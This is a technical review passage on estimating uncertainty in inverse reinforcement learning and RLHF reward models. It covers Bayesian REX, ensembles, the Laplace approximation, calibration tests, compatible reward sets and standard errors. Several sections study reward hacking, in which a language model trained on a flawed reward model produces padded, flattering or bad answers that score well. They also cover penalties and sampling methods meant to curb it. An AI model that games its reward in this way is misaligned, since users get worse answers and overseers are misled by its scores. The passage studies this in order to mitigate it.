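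When they knew the form of the constraint, Zhang and colleagues used a different procedure to estimate its limit from a single demonstration. In one task, a four-legged robot must stay above a position of −3. Their procedure estimated the limit at −2.05, and ICSDICE estimated it at −3.99. The errors are about the same size, but a limit of −2.05 is too strict, while a limit of −3.99 would let the robot enter the forbidden region. Neither estimate comes with an interval, so a user couldn't tell how large the error might be or in which direction.

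The method's proof that alternatives with higher reward must break a rule assumes that the expert's behaviour is the best possible. If the expert overlooked a better route, the method may learn to forbid it. Errors in the learned model of the robot's movements can also produce false alternatives. The output is a single neural network, which doesn't show where these mistakes may have occurred. Zhang and colleagues leave uncertainty about the reward and the dynamics to future work.

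## Are reward models trained on comparisons well calibrated?

Most of the methods described so far learn from what a person did, so they need a model of everything else the person could have done. Companies that build language models mostly use comparisons instead. They show someone two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and train a neural network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

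### Two options at a time

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ is

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. A gap of 1 between the scores gives a preference of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over $n$ comparisons, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other one:

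$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the training loss if the reward model gave the preferred answer a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it gave 27%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this training method as logistic regression on reward differences.

Comparisons remove the need for planning and Q-values, because we can add up the reward of each finished answer or complete route. They can also cover options that the person has never had. We could ask our driver to choose between the scenic road and the ferry on a day when the ferry isn't running. The trips left the ferry's 90% interval at −2.94 to 2.94, and one choice of the ferry would move it to −1.24 to 3.65.

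The difficulty is now the size of the network. The smallest language model that *RewardUQ* turns into a reward model has 0.6 billion weights. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior over all of them would need a covariance matrix with 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> entries. Sampling would avoid the matrix, but each step of the random walk would have to run the whole network on every answer in the training data, which is about 124,000 answers for one of the smaller datasets.

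### Sampling only the last layer

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this cost with a method called Bayesian REX. Their learner watches recorded Atari games, ranked from worst to best, without seeing the game score:

1. Train a network that turns each screen into 64 numbers, called features. The training tasks include predicting the rankings, the player's action between two screens, and the next screen.
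2. Freeze the network and define the reward of a screen as a weighted sum of its features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. The total reward of a recorded game is then $w\cdot\Phi$, where $\Phi$ adds up the features over the whole game and needs to be computed only once.
3. Run a random walk over the 64 weights, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the rankings.

Each step of the walk needs only a few multiplications. Twelve ranked games give 66 pairs, and using those pairs to draw 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of GPU training per sample, so 100,000 samples would take over a century.

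Policies trained on the posterior mean scored higher than the best recorded game in all five Atari games tested. They also beat policies trained on the MAP reward in three of the five, most clearly in the racing game Enduro, where they scored 488 against 135. In small grid worlds, standard Bayesian IRL did better with more than five optimal demonstrations, and Bayesian REX did better with only ranked, imperfect ones.

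The samples also give a distribution over how good a policy is. Brown and colleagues compute a policy's expected features once, multiply them by every sampled $w$, and take the 5th percentile of the results as a 95% lower bound. They tested the bound on partly trained policies and on a policy that does nothing. The table also includes the policy trained on the MAP reward in Breakout.

| Policy | True score | Predicted mean | Predicted 5th percentile |
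|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout, weakest partly trained policy | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, MAP policy | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Breakout, does nothing, after two more rankings | 0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |
| Breakout, MAP policy, after two more rankings | 401 | 606.8 | 289.1 |

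In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator stops the game. The learned reward averages only about 0.001 per step, but over that many steps the predicted total is very high. A developer who saw only the mean would choose this policy. The 5th percentile of the total is low, because a small uncertainty about each step's reward becomes very large when added up over the whole game.

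The bound works less well in Breakout, where it ranks doing nothing above the weakest real policy and ranks the best policy, the MAP policy, last. Brown and colleagues suggest that the MAP policy's low bound reflects a lack of evidence. The best game in the training data scored only 32, so the rankings could not rule out that hitting the upper rows of bricks is bad. When they added one recorded game of doing nothing and one of the MAP policy to the rankings, the bounds put both in the right place.

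These tests check whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but not whether 95% of the bounds hold. Brown and colleagues scale every $w$ to length 1, so the predicted returns are not in game points. The posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the 64 features. If the frozen network gives two different screens the same features, every sampled reward function gives them the same reward, so the samples can't reflect uncertainty about whether the rewards should differ.

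### Ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation

Researchers have adapted three methods of estimating uncertainty to language model reward models, all of which need little compute. *RewardUQ* puts them in a common form, where each method assigns an answer a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$. The interval for the score is $r \pm cu$, where the user chooses $c$.

An ensemble consists of $K$ reward models that start from different random weights. The score is their average and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

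$$r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-r)^2}$$

Training $K$ complete language models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tests two versions that need less. One puts 20 small networks on top of a single frozen language model. The other trains eight LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify all of the model's layers. In both, a penalty keeps each member close to its random starting point so that the members stay different. The spread of their scores therefore depends on the developer's choice of starting points and penalty as well as on the data. It is also a noisy estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance computed from five members has a typical error of 71%, and from 20 members 32%.

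Dropout makes an ensemble from a single model by randomly switching off parts of the network, both during training and when scoring new answers. Scoring an answer with 20 random patterns gives 20 scores, and the formulas above apply to them. The version in *RewardUQ* trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model.

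The spread from dropout depends heavily on the dropout rate $p$, the share of the network that is switched off. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of features $z_i$ with fixed weights $\theta_i$. The variance from dropout is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\theta_i^2 z_i^2$$

Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1, two of the values that *RewardUQ* tries, makes the standard deviation 3.3 times larger. The formula doesn't include the number of comparisons, so more data reduces the standard deviation only if it changes the weights.

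The Laplace approximation starts from Bayes' rule. It finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there. For the last layer of a reward model, where $z$ is the list of features of an answer, this gives

$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I,\qquad u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th preference and λ is the inverse variance of the prior. If no comparison has answers that differ in some feature, only λ contributes to $H$ for that feature, so the uncertainty about its weight stays as wide as the prior, as it should for the ferry.

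We can test the Laplace approximation on our driver because we know the exact posterior. After three choices of the fast road and one of the scenic road, the Laplace interval for the gap is −0.73 to 2.12, and the exact interval is −0.65 to 2.49. After thirty choices of the fast road and ten of the scenic road, the Laplace interval is 0.46 to 1.61, and the exact interval is 0.50 to 1.67.

*RewardUQ* leaves the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ out of the formula so that updating $H$ takes less computation when new comparisons arrive. Each factor is at most 1/4, so where the data dominate the prior, omitting them makes $H$ at least four times too large and $u$ at most half its proper value. The published formulas also average the loss over the comparisons to find the peak but sum over them to compute $H$, so the two steps imply different priors. The framework sets $c$ to 0.5 for this method and 2 for dropout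 and the ensemble of small networks. The width of the intervals is therefore largely a design choice.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, an extension that applies the approximation to the adapters in every layer. The paper also proposes a reward model that infers a posterior over the reward from a few example comparisons supplied when someone uses it.

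### Disagreement about nothing

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't determine that constant, and each member of an ensemble can end up with a different one.

Suppose one member scores two answers 3 and 2, and another scores them 8 and 7. Both give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, so they agree on everything the comparisons can measure. But the standard deviation of each answer's score across the two members is 3.5. With $c = 2$, the interval for the preference probability runs from almost 0 to almost 100%.

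The remedy is to centre the scores. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty proportional to $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$ for each pair. The squared sum is 25 for the first member and 225 for the second. If both score the answers 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the penalty falls to zero and the spread between them disappears, without changing any preference. According to *RewardUQ*, developers often overlook this step.

Centring doesn't fix a related problem. *RewardUQ* widens the interval for each answer separately before comparing the two. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their gap is only 0.45. With $c = 1$, the separate intervals let the gap move by 2 in either direction. The resulting bounds on the preference are safe but far too wide.

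### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, a February 2026 study from ETH Zurich, compared methods using two families of language models. Qwen 3 models are general-purpose and have up to 32 billion weights. Skywork models are versions of Qwen 3 that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The team trained models with each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets. They then tested all the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs where the better answer is known.

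To rank the methods, they count a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 80 pairs out of 100, is confident about 40 of those, and is also confident about two of its 20 mistakes. Its score is

$$\frac{40}{80+0.2\times 20}-\frac{2}{20+0.2\times 80}=0.42$$

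A model with the same accuracy whose intervals all had zero width would score 0.40, and at 90% accuracy it would score 0.62. Accuracy alone can therefore raise the score considerably.

The Laplace approximation had the best ranking score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen, which did much better with Skywork than with Qwen 3. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the team attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the team's calibration plots show that the smaller models, rather than the larger ones, are slightly overconfident when their predictions are far from 50%.

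The team measured calibration with the expected calibration error. This metric groups predictions with similar stated probabilities, compares each group's average probability that people prefer a given answer with the share of pairs in which they did, and averages the differences. The error was typically below 0.1, an average gap of less than ten percentage points.

The team discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 on their validation data before choosing the best ones, so that result describes methods selected for good calibration. A low calibration error is also easy to achieve. The team tests every pair in both orders, so a model that always answers 50% has an error of exactly zero, and the smallest models' predictions did cluster near 50%.

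The test of the intervals, where the error was usually below 0.04, has a similar problem. It counts an error only if people prefer the answer less often than the lower bound or more often than the upper bound, so an interval from 0 to 100% has zero error. The test also averages over groups of pairs. If the lower bound is 60% for two pairs whose true probabilities are 50% and 90%, the group's average is 70% and the bound passes, although it is wrong for the first pair.

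Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers. They converted each model's scores into a probability that each answer is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is less informative on such tasks because a small error can make an answer completely wrong.

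They also prove that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on rankings. Suppose people rank three answers in all six possible orders equally often. A model could assign a probability of 1/3 each to one order and its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It would correctly predict 50% for every pair, but its probability for every full ranking would be wrong by a factor of two.

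### Calibrated choices and uncalibrated rewards

Even perfect calibration on pairs would not make individual scores reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score can't be read as a probability because only the gaps between scores matter, so a developer who wants to block answers below some level of quality needs an additional calibration step. A more serious problem is that calibration tests average over typical answers, while optimisation moves beyond them.

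Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Suppose a language model writes a good answer 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes one of 100 bad answers. The true reward is 0 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, but the scorer gives bad answers +1. Only 0.2% of random test pairs contain one good and one bad answer. In those pairs, the scorer puts the chance that the bad answer is preferred at 73%, when it is really 27%. The calibration error over all pairs is about 0.001, a hundredth of the 0.1 in *RewardUQ*.

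RLHF usually rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. With $\pi$ as the original model and κ as the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi_r(y)\propto\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa}$$

With κ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The trained model gives a bad answer 96% of the time.

This failure is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. It occurs because the policy is trained to produce high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, compares this to selective inference, in which researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to judge it. According to the review, the typical results are repetitive, wordy or stylistically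 exaggerated answers that score well but that people rate poorly.

Errors in a reward model's scores don't by themselves make optimisation harmful. Suppose the quality of a model's answers and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model writes 512 answers and we keep the one with the highest score, its score is 4.3 on average and its true quality is about 2.2, so the real improvement is about half what the score suggests.

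Rare, large errors matter more when the reward model chooses among more answers. Suppose one answer in 500 has a quirk that the reward model greatly overrates. A batch of eight answers contains such an answer 1.6% of the time, and a batch of 512 contains one 64% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring answer then improves quality in small batches and reduces it in large ones. Experiments regularly find that quality rises and then falls as the batch grows.

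### Penalising disagreement

If developers knew which of a reward model's scores were unreliable, they could lower those scores before optimising. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) traces how this idea developed. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues showed that as training continues, the reward model's score diverges from that of a stronger model that stands in for human judgement. Later that year, Thomas Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of three to ten reward models and tested three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking.

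Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion soon afterwards, but warned that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking because their members can share the same errors. If every member has learned from the same comparisons that long answers are better, they will all overrate a long and useless answer, so the variance and the penalty will both be small. Taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than taking the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

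Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are special cases of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace our distribution over an answer's reward with a worse one, but pays a price for changing it. With κ as the price, the score to use in training is

$$\tilde r=-\kappa\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big]$$

This equals the average when κ is very large and approaches the lowest score as κ approaches zero. If the distribution is Gaussian, it equals the average minus the variance times 1/(2κ), a factor that Coste and colleagues had to choose by trial.

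If eight members of a ten-member ensemble score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the average is 1.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| κ | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.91 |

With κ = 0.2, the Gaussian version scores the answer far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a few members don't provide enough information to estimate anything more complicated. Their paper reports no experiments.

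Bayes' rule alone does not justify penalising uncertainty. RLHF maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. As in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, averaging this objective over the posterior replaces each score with its posterior mean and adds no variance term. Hahami and colleagues even use a Bayesian interpretation of the same objective to derive a version of their formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the score. Subtracting the variance makes sense for a developer who cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than achieving good ones, or who doesn't trust the posterior. The second reason is strong here, because the spread of an ensemble is at best a rough substitute for a posterior, and the policy will move towards the answers where that substitute fails.

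### Penalties in 2026

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unusual an answer is instead of comparing several reward models. They train a small network to reproduce a frozen reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike its training data, and they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. This requires only one extra network and no new human judgements.

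They tested the method by having a language model with 3 billion weights write up to 512 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest adjusted score. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the other two tests, of harder mathematics and of varied reasoning tasks, were unfamiliar to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

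| Test | Reward model alone, at the best number of answers | Reward model alone, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers | Both, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from over-optimisation only when it was heavily weighted. With 512 answers, accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty had a weight of 0.2 and the reward model 0.8, and 81.0% when the weights were reversed.

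On the other two tests, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and the reward model together. The penalty alone picks the most ordinary answer, so the gains there came from avoiding a bad reward model. Yu and colleagues' measure also isn't a distribution over rewards. A large error by the small network means an answer is unusual, but it gives no range for how good the answer might be, so there is nothing to calibrate. An excellent unusual answer gets the same penalty as an equally unusual one that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

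Other work changes how the training algorithm uses doubtful scores. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, study GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with others the language model wrote for the same prompt. In their example, someone asks for a brief tip. A good, short answer scores 8, and a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so training slightly discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the padded one.

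Pan and colleagues calculate an interval for each score by a method that needs no posterior. They then multiply the answer's influence on training by

$$\frac{\text{variance of the true rewards in the group}}{\text{variance of the true rewards in the group}+\text{noise variance of this score}}$$

If the noise variance of the padded answer's score is four times the variance of the true rewards, the answer keeps a fifth of its influence. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments in the main text measure only how well the intervals identify reliable predictions. On the half of the answers that each method was most certain about, the paper's method explained 54.3% of the variation in human helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. The paper leaves broader tests of training to future work and notes that the intervals may be less reliable if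 the answers shift a lot during training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the spread of an ensemble with the disagreement among three simulated annotators, and multiplies uncertain rewards by a factor that shrinks them instead of subtracting a penalty. Applying this to reward models trained on comparisons would require care, because their scores have no fixed zero. Halving a score of 4 lowers it to 2, but halving a score of −4 raises it to −2, which makes an uncertain bad answer look better.

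### Collecting labels where the errors are

All these penalties work only if uncertainty is high where the scores are wrong. In the example with 100 bad answers, the models in an ensemble trained on ordinary answers could all give the bad ones similarly high scores, and no penalty would apply. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask which answers a human expert should check before training begins.

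Checking ordinary answers is inefficient because so few of them are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a theorem about a scorer that corrects its score only for the exact answers an expert has checked. If 0.1% of ordinary answers are bad and κ = 0.1, as before, the theorem implies that even after 71,000 checks, there is a 95% probability that the trained model would still give a bad answer at least 72% of the time.

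The proposed alternative, envelope sampling, first trains the language model on the uncorrected scorer. It then draws answers from that model, favouring the rarer ones, for the expert to check. About 1,540 checks would find all 100 bad answers with 95% probability, and the final model would almost never give them. In experiments with clinical notes and with flattery of users, reward hacking persisted after correcting the scorer on ordinary answers but decreased after correcting it on envelope samples.

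The method's theory assumes that the true reward differs from the scorer's by at most a known amount, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge is usually impossible to verify. The gap between 71,000 and 1,540 also exaggerates the benefit for a real reward model, which would apply what it learned from one bad answer to similar ones and so need fewer checks of either kind.

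## Can uncertainty be measured without a posterior?

Rather than approximate a posterior, some researchers aim for a guarantee that needs no prior. They design a procedure that outputs a range, or a set of reward functions, and prove that, whatever the truth is, the output will contain it for, say, 95% of the datasets the procedure might receive. Identifiability is still a problem for such a procedure.

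### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

In the maximum entropy model, researchers know exactly which rewards behaviour cannot separate. Attach any number $c(s)$ to each state and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')\mid s,a]$$

The person's choice probabilities stay the same in every state. Conversely, any reward function that produces the same behaviour has this form, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026).

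In the earlier example of the village on the scenic road, taking the scenic road has a reward of 0, continuing from the village to town has a reward of 0.5, and γ is 0.9. Let $c$ be −5 in the village and 0 everywhere else. The scenic road's reward rises to 4.5, and the reward for continuing to town falls to −4.5. The trip's total discounted reward is still 4.5 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 0.45, because the 5 subtracted on leaving the village is discounted to 4.5, which cancels the 4.5 added on entering it.

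The same happens on any journey. The added terms, discounted and summed, are

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[c(s_t)-\gamma\,c(s_{t+1})\big] = c(s_0)$$

because every number after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value of every policy therefore rises by $c(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. If two policies start from the same place, the difference between their values is the same under $r$ and $r'$. Behaviour can thus show how much better one policy is than another, even though it doesn't determine the reward of any single road.

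This works only if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Suppose a bypass opens and the scenic road now leads straight to town. The scenic trip is worth 0 under $r$ and 4.5 under $r'$, while the fast road is worth 1 under both. The two reward functions fit every past trip equally well, but the fast road is now better under $r$ and the scenic road is better under $r'$.

### The set of compatible rewards

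A method can also report the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell's inequalities describe this set. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Metelli and colleagues were the first to analyse how much data a learner needs to estimate it.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study decisions with a fixed number of steps $H$, no discounting and an expert who never errs. A reward function is compatible with the expert's policy if and only if it has the form

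$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')] - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s]$$

where $h$ is the step, $V_h$ can be any function of the state, and $A_h$ can be any function that is never negative. The terms in $V$ are the harmless changes from the previous formula. The last term is a penalty of any size on the actions that the expert avoids.

In this framework, the set depends only on which actions the expert ever takes. If our driver always takes the fast road, the scenic road may be worse by any amount. If the driver takes the scenic road even once, the two roads must be equally good. The set therefore gives a gap of exactly zero whether the driver takes one scenic trip in 4 or one in 1,000.

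Metelli and colleagues measure the error in an estimated set of reward functions by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward function in either the estimated set or the true set to the closest one in the other. The guarantee is that this error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For problems with 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, and effects that can change from step to step, their theorem implies that meeting this guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03 takes at least 6.8 million observations on average in the hardest case. That is true even if the learner already knows the expert's policy and can try any action in any state.

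Restricting the rewards can make the set unstable. Suppose one exit leads to a quiet road 51% of the time and another 50%, and the driver picks the first. If rewards depend only on the state, the driver must like the quiet road at least as much as the alternative. But if we estimate from our data that the first exit leads there only 49% of the time, the same choice implies the opposite preference. Metelli and colleagues use a similar case to show that small errors about the environment can cause large errors in the set when rewards depend only on the state. They prove that this doesn't happen when rewards can also depend on the action.

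Most applications have a fixed dataset and no chance to experiment. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that a learner then can't estimate the compatible set even with unlimited data, because the data don't show where untried actions lead. They instead estimate two sets that can be learned: an inner set of rewards that fit the behaviour in every environment consistent with the data, and an outer set of rewards that fit it in at least one. Their algorithm, PIRLO, allows for sampling error by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one, so that the true set lies between them with probability at least 1 − δ. An empty inner set and an outer set containing every reward would also meet this condition, so they require both estimates to be accurate.

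PIRLO can quickly classify any proposed reward function as compatible, incompatible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using it to check the output of other IRL algorithms, and tried it on recorded motorway driving.

If the only data are the expert's own trips, the inner set contains only reward functions that give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. For example, a person may drive past a café to get to work on time. A reward function that values the café, but values punctuality more, is not in the inner set, because the data don't show that stopping makes the driver late. Lazzati and colleagues note that this restriction brings IRL close to plain imitation. Fixing this requires data from someone who tried other actions.

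### Planning with a set

The posterior and the compatible set differ most for the ferry, where the posterior equals the prior and the set is the full range the researcher allowed, such as −1 to 1. The set describes the evidence more accurately, because the extra detail in the posterior comes entirely from the prior.

But a set is harder to use, because without probabilities a planner can't compute a mean, a CVaR or an expected information gain. It can plan for the worst case, but the worst case for the ferry is always the lowest reward the researcher allowed. A planner that uses this worst case will avoid the ferry until someone sees the driver choose one.

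Some methods therefore choose a single member of the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) puts a prior over the compatible set and plans with the average reward, which has a simple formula. This average is Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean. Operations researchers have a similar problem in inverse optimisation, where they infer the objective or the constraints behind observed decisions. The most common rule, according to Chan, Mahmood and Zhu's *Inverse Optimization* (2021), picks the compatible parameters closest to a prior guess. In the ferry example, this rule would return the prior guess itself.

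### Revealed preference

A compatible set can also be empty, and economists use this to test whether a person is maximising anything. Revealed preference theory infers tastes from what people buy at different prices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the theory to machines. In its main example, a drone varies its movements to test whether an enemy radar is optimising its response.

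Suppose a traveller spends 10 a month on road trips and ferry trips. In the first month, a road trip costs 1 and a ferry trip costs 2, and the traveller buys two road trips and four ferry trips. In the second month the prices are reversed, and the traveller buys four road trips and two ferry trips. Each month, the traveller could have bought the other month's trips for 8. The traveller therefore preferred each bundle to the other, so no utility function that rises with every extra trip can explain both purchases.

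Afriat's theorem covers any number of purchases. Let $\alpha_k$ be the prices and $\beta_k$ the quantities bought on occasion $k$. Some increasing utility function explains all the purchases if and only if there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ such that, for every pair of occasions,

$$\phi_s - \phi_k \le \lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_k)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of purchase $k$, and $\lambda_k$ measures how much the person would have valued extra money at the time. Solving a linear programme either finds such numbers or shows that none exist. An equivalent test is to look for cycles of contradictory choices, like the traveller's.

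If the traveller had bought four road trips and three ferry trips in the first month, and three road trips and four ferry trips in the second, each purchase would have cost 11 at the other month's prices. The inequalities would then require only that $\phi_2 - \phi_1$ lie between $-\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_1$, so the traveller could prefer either month's trips. Krishnamurthy argues that a point estimate is not useful here, because any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the same purchases. He recommends estimating the set of utility functions that explain the purchases and using it to predict responses to new prices.

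The test can detect inconsistency only if prices vary in the right way. If prices and the budget never change, any pattern of spending passes, since the person may be indifferent between all the bundles they bought. Our driver's trips pass for the same reason. A single slip makes an otherwise consistent person fail the exact test, so Krishnamurthy also discusses a statistical version for noisy observations.

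### Standard errors

Maximum entropy IRL returns no measure of how sharply its likelihood peaks. Economists use the same formula in dynamic discrete choice models, such as Rust's 1987 model of decisions about replacing bus engines, and have long reported this sharpness as a standard error. Maximum likelihood, which Rawat and Rust list among the main ways to estimate such models, gives standard errors based on the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak.

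For our driver, the curvature after $n$ trips is $np(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of fast trips, and the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

The standard error of the estimated gap is 1.15 after four trips and 0.37 after forty. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, 1.10. This calculation is the Laplace approximation without the prior.

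| Report | Fast minus scenic, 3–1 record | Fast minus scenic, 30–10 record | Ferry minus scenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 90% credible interval | −0.65 to 2.49 | 0.50 to 1.67 | −2.94 to 2.94 |
| Likelihood, 90% confidence interval | −0.80 to 3.00 | 0.50 to 1.70 | No limits |
| Compatible set, expert who never errs | 0 | 0 | Any allowed value |

The curvature for the ferry is zero, so its standard error is infinite. In practice, the software reports an error, or the researcher fixes the value by assumption. The same problem arises with many reward weights at once. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the curvature to build an ellipsoidal confidence set. If the chosen environments provide no information about some combination of weights, the curvature is zero and the ellipsoid is unbounded in that direction.

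Standard errors are reliable only with enough data. A driver who takes the fast road with probability 75% will take it on every one of four trips 32% of the time. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap between the roads is then infinite, and the standard-error formula gives no usable interval, a problem that a prior avoids.

A 90% confidence interval is right for about 90% of the records that a given driver could produce, which is different from a 90% posterior probability that this driver's reward is inside. Suppose again that nine drivers in ten are type B, for whom the gap is −1, and the rest are type A, for whom it is 1. The 3–1 record gives an interval from −0.80 to 3.00, which contains type A's gap but not type B's. Only 6% of type B drivers produce this record, so it causes few errors among type B drivers as a whole. But type B is so common that 55% of the drivers with this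 record are type B, and the interval is wrong for all of them.

### The log of the policy as a stand-in reward

Traditional discrete choice models describe the reward with a few parameters. If that description is wrong, the estimates can be biased and the standard errors meaningless. Flexible IRL methods avoid this restriction but usually provide no valid intervals. In December 2025, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus released a method, revised in November 2026, that gives intervals for policy values without restricting the form of the reward.

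The method starts from an identity. In the maximum entropy model, with rewards in units where β = 1, the observed policy satisfies

$$\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a)-V(s) = r(s,a) - V(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

This is the formula for equivalent rewards with $c(s) = -V(s)$. The log of the policy is therefore a reward function that produces the same behaviour as the true one and gives the same differences between policy values. A researcher can estimate it from the choices without solving a planning problem.

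For the driver, the stand-in rewards are −0.29 for the fast road and −1.39 for the scenic one, the same values AIRL finds. The current mix of trips averages −0.56. Always taking the fast road would average −0.29, an improvement of 0.27. Any other reward function that explains the trips gives the same difference.

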